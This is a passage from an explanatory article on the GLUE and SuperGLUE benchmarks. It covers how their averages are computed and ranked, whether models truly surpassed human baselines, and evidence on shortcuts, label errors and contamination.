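| COPA | Accuracy | 50.0 | 70.6 |
| MultiRC | F1, exact match | 61.1, 0.3 = 30.7 | 70.0, 24.0 = 47.0 |
| ReCoRD | Token F1, exact match | 33.4, 32.5 = 33.0 | 72.0, 71.3 = 71.7 |
| RTE | Accuracy | 50.3 | 71.6 |
| WiC | Accuracy | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| WSC | Accuracy | 65.1 | 64.3 |
| **Average** | | **47.1** | **69.0** |

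A SuperGLUE average of 47 is thus the real zero of the scale. On WSC, BERT-large did worse than the baseline.

Every task has the same weight, whatever its size or difficulty. Wang and colleagues write that they chose this simple approach because they lacked a fair criterion for weighting the tasks.

Because the average weights every task equally, each example in a small task affects it more than each example in a large one. The RTE development set has 277 examples, so changing one answer moves the RTE score by 0.36 points and an eight-task average by 0.045. The matched MNLI development set has 9,815 examples, so changing one answer there moves the average by about 0.0013 points, roughly 1/35 as much.

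CB is more extreme. Suppose its 56 development examples consist of 28 contradictions, 23 entailments and 5 examples of "neither", and a model gets everything right except one "neither", which it calls a contradiction. This one mistake lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, macro-averaged F1 by 4.3 points, the CB score by 3 points and the SuperGLUE average by almost 0.4 points.

Differences of this size can decide a ranking. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, the larger UltraBERT model leads the next-best model, the larger Ettin encoder, by 0.2 points on the GLUE average. UltraBERT scores 93.9 on RTE and Ettin scores 92.8, a difference of three answers. Both models average 90.5 on the other seven tasks.

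### Why published averages are hard to compare

BERT-large has at least three published GLUE averages: 80.5 on the GLUE website, 82.1 in Devlin and colleagues' paper introducing the model, and 85.2 in a paper by Park and colleagues, who took the figure from the paper on MosaicBERT, a later encoder. The differences come mostly from different ways of calculating the average.

The official score covers nine tasks, but Devlin and colleagues left out WNLI. They also reported only F1 for MRPC and QQP, and only Spearman for STS-B. Their 82.1 is the mean of nine columns because they counted MNLI's matched and mismatched test sets as two tasks. If MNLI counts once, the mean is 81.6, and adding WNLI at its majority baseline of 65.1 lowers it to 79.7. The remaining 0.8-point gap to the official 80.5 probably comes mainly from QQP, where accuracy is usually much higher than F1.

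The choice of measure matters most for MRPC and QQP. On MRPC, the best jointly trained model in the original GLUE paper scored 78.0 by accuracy, 84.4 by F1 and 81.2 by the mean of the two. Park and colleagues report accuracy, Devlin and colleagues report F1, and Dodge and colleagues report the mean. On QQP, the same GLUE model had an accuracy of 84.3 and an F1 of 63.1, so switching from F1 to accuracy on QQP alone adds 2.7 points to an eight-task average.

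The figure of 85.2 also uses development scores, whereas 80.5 and 82.1 are test scores. The two can differ even for an identical model. In QQP, for example, the mix of "yes" and "no" answers differs between the test and training sets, and F1 is sensitive to that mix. BERT-large scores 90.9 on QQP in the table by Park and colleagues (accuracy, development set) and 72.1 in its original paper (F1, test set). On RTE it scores 83.8 in the table and 70.1 in the paper, and training on MNLI first could largely explain that gap. The differences on these two tasks add about four points to the average, although the pretrained model is the same.

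Two averages can be compared only if they cover the same tasks, measures and data split. This is hard to check when a paper copies other models' scores from earlier publications, as Park and colleagues did for most of the GLUE scores in their comparison. They checked one case by fine-tuning the Ettin encoders themselves, and got averages within 0.2 points of the published ones. That is close by the field's standards, but UltraBERT's lead is also about 0.2 points.

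### CoLA as a distorting factor

Tasks with equal weights don't have equal influence on a ranking. A task on which all models score about the same can't separate them, so the tasks with widely spread scores decide the order. Park and colleagues compare eight encoders of up to 200 million parameters. The encoders' scores on SST-2 run from 93.0 to 96.3, a range of 3.3 points. The range is 12.8 points on RTE and 16.9 on CoLA (50.0 to 66.9), so CoLA has about five times as much influence on the average as SST-2.

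This matters because a high CoLA score does not always go with a generally better model. Park and colleagues found a case of this when they compared two pretraining methods. In BERT's method, the encoder predicts hidden words. In replaced-token detection, a small second network fills in the hidden words with plausible guesses, and the encoder learns to tell whether each word in the text is the original or a substitute. ELECTRA, an encoder from 2020, made this method popular.

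A 150-million-parameter encoder that had learned by predicting hidden words, using about a trillion tokens, was given a short extension of 100 billion tokens with replaced-token detection. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its average on the other seven tasks rose only from 91.2 to 91.7. The eight-task average went from 87.5 to 89.2, and CoLA alone accounts for about three-quarters of that gain.

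Park and colleagues attribute the jump to how similar the two tasks are. CoLA tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is acceptable, and replaced-token detection trains the encoder to judge whether each word fits its context. They conclude that the CoLA score reflects the form of the pretraining more than the general quality of the encoder, and they left CoLA out when they compared the two methods. They didn't run a control in which the encoder gets 100 billion more tokens of ordinary training. However, they had already trained it to the point where more tokens no longer helped, so a control would probably have changed little.

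Excluding CoLA is reasonable for their question, which was whether replaced-token detection makes encoders better at classification in general. It is less clear that other comparisons should exclude it. An encoder trained this way is better at spotting ungrammatical sentences, and someone building a grammar checker would want to know that. Park and colleagues themselves include CoLA in the 91.0 average they report for UltraBERT. When models were pretrained differently, the safest practice is to report the average both with and without CoLA.

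### Other ways to combine the scores

The main criticism of the plain mean is that it adds up quantities on different scales. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, point out that a task whose scores vary much more than the others will largely determine the ranking. They argue that rescaling the measures would help but would still ignore how hard each task is. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, make the more basic objection that a mean lets a model make up for poor results on one task with good results on another, and it isn't obvious that a mean should allow this.

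Developers can take advantage of this by training specially for some of the tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) gives a formula for the gain needed to reach first place. A model that trails by Δ points on an average of m tasks must gain m × Δ points in total, from any of the tasks. A model that is 0.2 points behind on an average of eight tasks therefore needs 1.6 points, which would take five more right answers on the RTE development set but about 158 on MNLI.

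One proposed remedy is to use a different mean. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, recalculated the leaderboards with the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) and the harmonic mean, which both penalise low scores more heavily than the arithmetic mean does. The human baseline then rose from 16th place to first on GLUE, and from third to first on SuperGLUE, ahead of Microsoft's DeBERTa model.

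The order on SuperGLUE changed because Shavrina and Malykh included the two diagnostic sets, not because they used a different mean. The official average omits these sets, and people do much better on them than DeBERTa. With all ten scores, people lead even on the ordinary mean, by 89.4 to 88.3. With only the eight official tasks, DeBERTa leads on the geometric mean too, by 89.9 to 89.1. The GLUE result may have the same problem, since the paper counts 11 tasks there.

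Colombo and colleagues prefer to combine ranks instead of scores. They rank the models on each task, and the model with the lowest sum of ranks wins. This is the Borda count, a voting rule, with tasks in place of voters. Suppose model A scores 70 on CoLA, 95 on SST-2 and 85 on RTE, while model B scores 64, 96 and 86. Model A has the higher mean, 83.3 against 82.0, but only because of CoLA. Model B wins under the Borda count, with a rank sum of 4 against 5, because it scores higher on the other two tasks.

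The Borda count changed the real leaderboards less than it changed this example. Colombo and colleagues applied it to 105 systems on GLUE and 24 on SuperGLUE, and the top system stayed the same on both. They measured the agreement between the old and new rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was 0.92 for GLUE and 0.91 for SuperGLUE, so about 96% of pairs kept their order. Most changes were among close competitors. On GLUE, one system rose from 11th to 8th, and two fell out of the top ten.

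Rofin and colleagues found larger effects. In their sample of 30 GLUE systems, the Borda count left the first four places unchanged, but τ over the whole ranking was only 0.41. Their smaller sample may explain part of the disagreement. Under two of their other voting rules that mainly reward first places, the human baseline on GLUE rose 13 places to second, because people had the best scores on several tasks, including RTE and MNLI.

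Unlike the mean, ranking methods have the weakness that the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose two weak models are added to the example above, with 67 and 66 on CoLA and low scores elsewhere. They come between A and B on CoLA, so B drops from second to fourth on that task. B's sum of ranks rises to 6 while A's stays at 5, so A now wins, although neither A nor B has changed. When Rofin and colleagues built up the GLUE leaderboard one system at a time, new entries changed the Borda order about eight times on average but never changed the order by the mean.

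No ranking rule avoids every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these is that the order of two candidates shouldn't depend on a third. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for conditions under which this result doesn't apply to benchmarks, but reports that ranking by the plain mean is still the most common practice.

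## Did models surpass people on these benchmarks?

One model had passed the average human score on GLUE by July 2019, and another passed it on SuperGLUE at the end of 2020. But the human scores came mostly from crowdworkers who had seen only 20 or 30 practice examples, and a single task probably accounts for most of the models' first lead on GLUE and all of it on SuperGLUE.

### The scores from 2018 to 2022

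When GLUE appeared in 2018, Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 63.7 for the best model that was trained on one task at a time and used no pretraining beyond a fixed vector for each word. A model built on ELMo, an early pretrained network that gives a word different vectors in different sentences, averaged 66.5. GPT then reached 72.8, and BERT-large reached 80.2 or 80.5, depending on the paper.

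In May 2019, Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* estimated the human average on GLUE at 87.1. The best model at the time, Liu and colleagues' multi-task model, scored 83.9. About six weeks later, XLNet, a newer pretrained model, scored 88.4. The top score has risen slowly since then. Microsoft reported 90.8 for DeBERTa in January 2021, and *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* reports 91.3 for Vega v1 on 1 January 2022.

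SuperGLUE started with a much larger gap between models and people. The best BERT baseline, which had extra training on related tasks, averaged 71.5, while people averaged 89.8. Models closed the gap in about a year and a half, although Wang and colleagues had expected this to be hard. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, reached 89.3. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) dates the first score above the human average to 29 December 2020, when its 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 89.9.

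A Google system called T5 + Meena followed with 90.2 on 5 January 2021 (Endicott, *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*). Microsoft retook the lead a day later with 90.3, using an ensemble, which combines the answers of several fine-tuned models.

Commenting on these results in VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, Samuel Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's organisers, saw no reason to think that the benchmark could detect much further progress, and no successor was on the way. The top score rose by only one point in the next 21 months. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reports a score of 91.3 for its 6-billion-parameter model, Vega v2, on 8 October 2022. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, still lists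 Vega v2 first and reports that active competition ended in 2022.

It is unclear whether Vega v2 got its score within SuperGLUE's rules. On most tasks, Zhong and colleagues used transductive fine-tuning, in which a model labels new texts itself and then trains on its own answers. They wanted to narrow the gap between the training and test sets, but they don't make clear whether the new texts included the test texts, which the rules forbid developers to use.

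### Where the human scores come from

For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman hired workers through an online platform. For each task, a worker read brief instructions, answered 20 examples from the development set and checked their answers against the correct ones. Workers who got less than 65% right could not continue, but this filter was weak because the platform could not fully stop them from changing their answers after seeing the correct ones.

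The remaining workers labelled a random sample of 500 test examples per task (145 for WNLI). Five people answered each example, and the majority answer counted as the human answer, except on STS-B, where Nangia and Bowman averaged the five ratings. Workers earned an average of $7.60 an hour for the practice and $17 for the main work.

Wang and colleagues took SuperGLUE's human score for RTE from Nangia and Bowman, and the human scores for WiC, MultiRC and ReCoRD from the papers that introduced these datasets. For the other four tasks, they hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk at an average of $23.75 an hour. Each worker practised on up to 30 development examples. Those who completed at least five and scored at or above the median then labelled 100 test examples per task, or all 146 for WSC. Again, five people answered each example, and the majority answer counted.

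*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes the other methods used for the three scores borrowed from the dataset papers (NLU is natural language understanding). For MultiRC, four native speakers voted on each answer. For ReCoRD, 2,257 crowdworkers took part and were paid an average of $3.60 an hour. The WiC score of 80 is the mean of individual scores between 79 and 82, without a vote.

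Voting can raise accuracy substantially. If five people each get 80% of the answers right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. People tend to get the same examples wrong, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, the human score on WiC would probably have been higher under the procedure used for RTE. On most of the other tasks, the human score measures the performance of a small panel, not a typical person.

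### Which tasks carried the lead

This table gives the SuperGLUE test scores of people and two leading systems, using the mean for tasks with two measures. The second column shows how much of the test set people answered, according to Declerck and colleagues.

| Task | Examples people answered | People | DeBERTa ensemble, January 2021 | Vega v2, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 of 3,245 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
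| CB | 100 of 250 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| COPA | 100 of 500 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | 166 of 166 paragraphs | 66.9 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 of 10,000 | 91.5 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| RTE | 500 of 3,000 | 93.6 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| WiC | 300 of 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| WSC | 146 of 146 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| **Average** | | **89.8** | **90.3** | **91.3** |

When the DeBERTa ensemble took first place, it was ahead of people on three tasks and behind on five. Its lead of 9.1 points on MultiRC added 1.1 points to its average, more than twice its overall lead of 0.5. Without MultiRC, people would have won by 93.1 to 92.3. Vega v2, by contrast, beat people on five tasks and would still be half a point ahead without MultiRC.

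On GLUE, the equivalent task was QQP, which uses Quora questions. BERT-large was already far ahead of people on it in 2019, with an accuracy of 89.3 against 80.4 and an F1 of 72.1 against 59.5. That gap adds 1.2 points to a nine-task average. If XLNet did about as well as BERT on QQP, this task alone accounts for nearly all of XLNet's 1.3-point lead over people.

People did badly on QQP partly because they lacked exact instructions. Nangia and Bowman did not have the material Quora used to create the dataset and could not find a short set of instructions that matched its labels. BERT could learn Quora's labelling habits from 364,000 examples, while the workers saw 20. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on only 1,000 QQP examples, its accuracy fell to 77.8 and its F1 to 55.8, both below the human scores.

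MNLI and RTE were the last GLUE tasks on which people outscored models, according to Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining*. The company announced that its Turing NLR v5 model had reached "human parity" on both, scoring 92.5 on MNLI against 92.4 for people. The human score comes from 500 examples and has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points either way, so a 0.1-point lead is too small to show that the model did better than people.

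### The dispute over "superhuman" scores

Declerck and colleagues argue that claims of superhuman performance on these benchmarks have no sound basis. They say that the best systems beat people on six of ten SuperGLUE datasets, counting the two diagnostic sets. One of the six is Winogender, where they list Vega v2's gender parity score of 100. A system can get that score by always giving the same answer. Vega v2 also scored −0.4 on the other diagnostic set, where random guessing would give about 0. One of SuperGLUE's simplest baselines has the same two scores, so Zhong and colleagues, who developed Vega v2, probably submitted placeholder answers. The models beat people on five of the eight tasks that count towards the average.

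Their main objection is that people and models answered different test examples. On seven of the ten datasets, people labelled only a sample of the test set, while models answered all of it. A random sample does not favour either side, but a small one makes the human score imprecise. On BoolQ, the human score of 89 from 100 examples has a margin of error of about six points, and DeBERTa led by 1.4. Sampling error from BoolQ and WiC alone gives the human average a standard error of about 0.5 points, as large as DeBERTa's overall lead. Vega v2's overall lead of 1.5 points is harder to explain by sampling error.

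MultiRC, the task that contributed most to the models' lead, may also lack a comparison of humans and models on identical examples. Wang and colleagues note that its human scores come from an earlier release, which contained only part of the test set they used. Declerck and colleagues, however, count the test set as fully annotated.

Another objection is that some labels are wrong. In one MultiRC example, the question is what affects an object's motion. "Mass of the object" is labeled right and "The object's mass" wrong. In another, an article reports that an art collector died at 81, but "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labeled right and "81" wrong. A careful reader will lose points on both. Such errors lower scores most under exact match, on which people scored only 51.9.

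Wrong labels give models an advantage over people only if the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn from thousands of training examples, as seems to have happened with QQP. Random errors would hurt both equally. Declerck and colleagues found their examples by reading through the data and did not estimate how common the errors are, so it isn't clear how much of the gap on MultiRC the errors explain.

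Some of the alleged errors are also debatable. In one CB example, a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", which is labeled as contradicting "they should abolish it". Declerck and colleagues object that not believing something is different from believing the opposite. But the task in CB is to judge what the speaker seems committed to, and most listeners would take this speaker to oppose abolition.

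For WiC, they checked the labels with 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. The participants judged whether a word had the same sense in each of six pairs of texts, and the majority agreed with the official label on only three. Eighteen of the 25 thought that "picture" meant the same in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself", but the pair is labeled as having different senses. Six examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and at least three of them also appear in the paper's list of problem cases. Still, the result suggests that people's score of 80 on WiC partly reflects disagreement about where one dictionary sense ends and another begins.

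Declerck and colleagues also criticise the low or unknown pay and the lack of detail about the annotators. They suggest that pay of $3.60 an hour may partly explain the human score on ReCoRD. Nobody has tested this by repeating the task at higher pay, but it is plausible. Poor documentation of human scores is still common in neighbouring fields. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images and found that 49 report a human baseline, but only one of those states a time limit.

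The researchers who produced the human scores anticipated much of this criticism. Nangia and Bowman call their human score a "conservative estimate" in their paper's subtitle, and Wang and colleagues describe the GLUE score as that of non-experts. There is good evidence that better-prepared people would score higher. On CoLA, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 in an earlier study.

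Nangia and Bowman also rescored people and BERT on only those examples where all five workers agreed. The human average rose from 87.1 to 93.7 and BERT's from 80.5 to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. This comparison favours people because it removes many of the examples they found hard. But some of the largest human gains were on QQP and MRPC, which fits the explanation that vague instructions had lowered the workers' scores.

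The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The human averages were meant as a low estimate of what people can do, so a model that beats them has not necessarily beaten people. Declerck and colleagues concede that the evidence doesn't show people to be better either, since nobody has compared the two under fair conditions. Even He and colleagues, who announced DeBERTa's result as a milestone, wrote that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding.

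"Above human" on these leaderboards means that a model fine-tuned on a task's examples matched the dataset's labels more often than a few briefly trained people did. On SuperGLUE, Vega v2's leads on BoolQ and CB are within the sampling error of the human scores, and its lead on RTE is just outside it. Its clear leads are on ReCoRD, where the workers earned very little, and on MultiRC, where some labels contradict each other. On COPA and WSC, the human panels made no mistakes, so a model could at best tie them.

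## Do high scores show that a model understands language?

A model with high scores might still not understand English, for two reasons. It may get the right answers in a way that works only on these datasets. Or it may do the tasks as intended, but the tasks cover too little of what understanding a language involves. Experiments, mostly on entailment tasks such as MNLI and RTE, can settle much of the first issue. The second issue depends more on what people mean by "understanding".

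### Clues in the wording

Each MNLI example pairs a premise from an existing source with a hypothesis written by a crowdworker. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. SNLI, an older entailment dataset, was built the same way, with image captions as premises.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that this procedure leaves clues to the label, called annotation artefacts, in the hypotheses. They trained a simple classifier, based mainly on words and pairs of neighbouring words, to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, 53.9% of MNLI's matched test set and 52.3% of its mismatched test set. Always giving the most frequent label gets about 35%. Judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise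 requires reading the premise, so the classifier must have learned the workers' habits.

One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis is vaguer ("at least three people"), the uncertain one gives the woman a motive, and the false one contains "not". Similar writing habits appear throughout SNLI and MNLI, although each of the five words most typical of MNLI's contradictions appears in fewer than 8% of them. Some habits may come from the instructions. SNLI's sample answer described two dogs in a field as animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in that dataset.

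Gururangan and colleagues tested how much real models depend on such clues by splitting the test sets into "easy" examples, which their classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three networks they tested (all older than BERT), scored 87.6% on the easy part of MNLI's matched set and 64.1% on the hard part. They conclude that the bulk of such models' success comes from the easy examples. That is a little strong, since those examples make up 54% of the set and supply about 61% of DIIN's right answers. A model that used only the classifier's clues would get almost none of the hard examples right, so DIIN evidently used the premise too, but the artefacts raised its score.

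Not every entailment task has this weakness. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a similar classifier on RTE's hypotheses, and its accuracy was only 47.7%, below chance. A stronger classifier might find some clues, but RTE scores probably depend little on them. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also guess the labels when language models, rather than people, wrote the hypotheses.

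### Rules of thumb that fail on HANS

A model that reads both texts can still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI rely on three rules of thumb, so they built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Each pair tests one of the rules, which always gives the answer "entailed". That answer is right for half the pairs and wrong for the rest. The table shows how a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI did.

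| Rule of thumb | A pair on which it fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a text entails anything made up of its own words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: it entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent: it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

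The same model scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS it labeled nearly every pair as entailed, including every pair in which the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first. Crowdworkers got 76% of a HANS sample right, and linguists got 97%. The crowdworkers did equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they were probably not following these rules.

BERT's training data favored the rules. In MNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that fit the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation.

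The fault therefore seemed to lie more in the data than in BERT. To test this, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to MNLI's training set, an increase of 8%. BERT then got practically all of HANS right, but it had partly learned the templates. When the researchers left some types of pair out of the extra data, BERT did well on some of those types and failed on others. It got 0% on pairs where an active sentence correctly restated a passive one, probably because all the passive sentences left in the extra data were in pairs labelled "not entailed", and BERT had learned that pattern as a new rule of thumb.

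With the extra data, BERT's HANS score rose from about 55% to 100%, but its MNLI score rose only from 84.1 to 84.4, so the two versions were barely distinguishable by MNLI score. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that even runs of one model can have similar MNLI scores and behave very differently on HANS.

Fine-tuned encoders still have this problem. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 52.4% on HANS over three seeds, and 1.4% on the pairs where the subsequence rule fails. Training designed to discourage shortcuts raised the overall score to 65.0%. The fine-tuned models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labeled 94.7% of HANS pairs "entailed".

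### The diagnostic set

Models had passed the average human score on GLUE by 2019, but Wang and colleagues reported that year that the models scored only 0.42 on the benchmark's own diagnostic set, compared with 0.80 for people. These scores use a version of the Matthews correlation for three answers, where 0 is the level expected from guessing. The human score came from six language-technology researchers who labelled 100 examples, so this was a tougher comparison than the one with crowdworkers on the main tasks.

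Models had improved on double negation but were near or below chance on some other features, including downward monotonicity. Wang and colleagues illustrate this feature with the timing of a meeting. If the timing has been set, someone has considered it. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the inference, so if nobody has considered the timing, nobody has set it. A model that correctly relates "set" to "considered" but doesn't account for the effect of "not" will get both directions wrong for the negated sentences, and so can do worse than guessing.

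Some of the gap reflects training data. On SuperGLUE's version of the set, which allows two answers, BERT-large scored 23 when it had learned entailment from RTE alone and 38 when it had trained on MNLI first, while people scored 77.

### How newer models do

Large text-generating models don't need fine-tuning, so they have less opportunity to learn patterns specific to one dataset. Their results on HANS depend on model size and on the prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that its 530-billion-parameter model scored at chance when given only the question but improved greatly when the prompt included a few solved examples. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small recent model, scored just 52.3% with solved examples.

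The better models are now very good at pure logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on whether conclusions followed from two premises, and six were right more than 95% of the time. The answers from Llama 3.2 1B, one of the weakest, matched whether a conclusion was believable more often than whether it followed.

GLUE's entailment tasks, though, depend on what an ordinary reader would conclude, which can differ from what strictly follows by logic. Logicians accept that "you must post the letter" entails "you must post the letter or burn it", but most people would not. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that models that reason before answering match people's judgements much less well when logic and everyday inference differ. Such a model could lose points on an entailment task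 for applying logic too strictly.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis provide the most direct evidence on shortcuts. They removed all the nouns from the examples, which makes many impossible for a person to answer, and measured how much of a model's lead over chance remained. RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, scores 87.8% on MNLI, 54.5 points above chance. Without nouns, it keeps 72% of that lead and still gets about 73% right. The table gives the figures for RoBERTa and four of the eight text-generating models in the study. ANLI is an entailment dataset for which people wrote hypotheses that fooled strong models, so it has fewer artefacts.

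| Model | MNLI: accuracy, share of lead kept | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8, 72% | 70.8, 19% | 56.1, 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9, 63% | 91.3, 40% | 75.2, 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3, 70% | 90.6, 30% | 61.6, 19% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5, 56% | 80.1, 48% | 71.4, 26% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8, 43% | 88.8, 34% | 77.9, 38% |

Every model except Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned before answering, kept at least 1.5 times as much of its lead on MNLI as on ANLI. (The RoBERTa figures for ANLI come from a larger version of the model.) The results on RTE were closer to those on ANLI than to those on MNLI. But when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the verbs instead, RoBERTa kept 85% of its lead on RTE, which suggests that much of that lead comes from matching names and other nouns.

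They then made 368 new pairs from texts dated after 1 September 2026. Some imitate MNLI's style, and others avoid its best-known clues. When nouns were removed, all eight text-generating models kept more of their lead on the imitations than on the other pairs. When only nouns and verbs remained, so that words such as "not" disappeared, all seven models tested this way kept more of their lead on the other pairs. The models were therefore using the clues. But they did not need the clues when the sentences were intact, because they also got 93% to 98% of the other pairs right. These figures are rough, since the new pairs are easier than MNLI and a single volunteer checked most of them.

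Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding". On MNLI, a model that draws the inference and one that exploits the clues can get the same score, so a different test is needed to tell them apart. Their study leaves out the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it doesn't show the limit of what current models can do.

### Wrong and disputed labels

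A model can also lose or gain points because the official answer is wrong. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) separates careless mistakes from examples with no clear answer. An example may have no clear answer because the instructions are too vague or because people reasonably read the text in different ways. For instance, most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some regulators have said that it does. Bowman and Dahl cite an earlier finding that about 20% of examples in several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous.

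Ambiguous examples account for most of the errors that top-scoring models still make. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, was marked wrong on, and found that all were open to interpretation to some degree. They compared the model's answers with a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each example. In one case, 31 of the 100 agreed with the model. In another, the model chose the majority's answer but lost the point because the official label was different. The model also got credit for an answer that most people rejected. The last few points on MNLI therefore partly measure agreement with the people who labelled the data.

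There is less evidence on RTE. For a Luxembourgish version of GLUE, *ltzGLUE* (2026) used one OpenAI model to correct a machine translation of RTE and another to check the labels. The second model marked nearly 10% of the labels as wrong. The translation may have caused some of these errors, and the model may have wrongly flagged other labels, so the error rate in English could be much lower. But even a third of the reported rate would mean nine wrong labels in the development set, and UltraBERT leads Ettin by only three answers on this task.

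### Have the models seen the examples?

GLUE's training and development labels have been public since 2018, and recent models train on huge amounts of web text. If that text includes the benchmark, a model may have memorized answers, a problem called contamination. The hidden test labels offer little protection, because most papers report development scores. *EmbBERT* (2025), which introduces an encoder for devices with less than two megabytes of memory, uses the development set as its test set.

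Madaan and colleagues looked for contamination by training two Llama-style models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so they knew exactly what the training text contained. They marked each test example that shared a sequence of eight tokens with that text, then compared the score on all examples with the score on the unmarked ones. The two scores were virtually identical on MNLI, SNLI and HANS. The larger model provides better evidence, because the smaller one did no better than chance on any of the three.

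Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of OLMo 2 for sequences of 13 tokens. They found the premises of 21% of MNLI examples, but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. Premises come from published writing, so a model can read one without seeing the example or its label. When they corrupted the examples, models lost about as much accuracy on those with premises found in the training text as on the rest. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a difference larger than sampling error, but these differences went in both directions, and chance alone would produce about four.

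A third method is to hide a word and ask the model to restore it. Qwen3.8-27B restored the word in 43% to 70% of cases on the sentence-pair tasks, but the word often appeared in the other sentence of the pair, so the model could have copied it rather than memorised it. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the example, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and no task stood out.

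These findings make it unlikely that memorised answers explain the high scores on MNLI, but they don't prove that the models never saw the data. The search covered an earlier version of OLMo's training text than the one used to train the tested models, and it would miss a copy in a different format. Neither study measured how memorisation affects encoders fine-tuned on small tasks such as RTE, where a few remembered answers would matter most.

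### Do the tasks stand for language understanding?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that even if a model did every task as intended, this would not show general language understanding. They describe a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test represents the ability it is supposed to measure.

Raji and colleagues call GLUE a sample of convenience, because its designers took the tasks that were available and filtered them by licence, format and difficulty. To measure a general ability, they argue, the designers would have chosen tasks systematically or from a theory of what the ability consists of. The tasks largely omit pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words, and don't test negation properly. They also mix knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of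 the world, which has no limit. All of them use only English text, whereas people also use language to deal with objects and with each other.

The call for proposals they attribute to GLUE was for SuperGLUE, but GLUE's organisers also built it from existing datasets, so the criticism applies to both. A convenient sample of tasks may still be a good one if it predicts how a model will do on other tasks, which researchers can measure.

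Some evidence suggests that high scores reflect language understanding. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT-large on MNLI before other tasks, its scores rose from 77.4 to 79.0 on BoolQ, from 79.7 to 87.6 on CB, and by 7.4 points on RTE. The writing habits of MNLI's crowdworkers can't easily explain the RTE gain, because RTE's hypotheses alone don't reveal the label. Part of that gain could come from word overlap, a shortcut that may work on both MNLI and RTE. The tasks are also similar, since each involves judging whether one text supports another. The results are therefore good evidence that skills carry over between such tasks, but not much evidence about how models handle conversation or humour.

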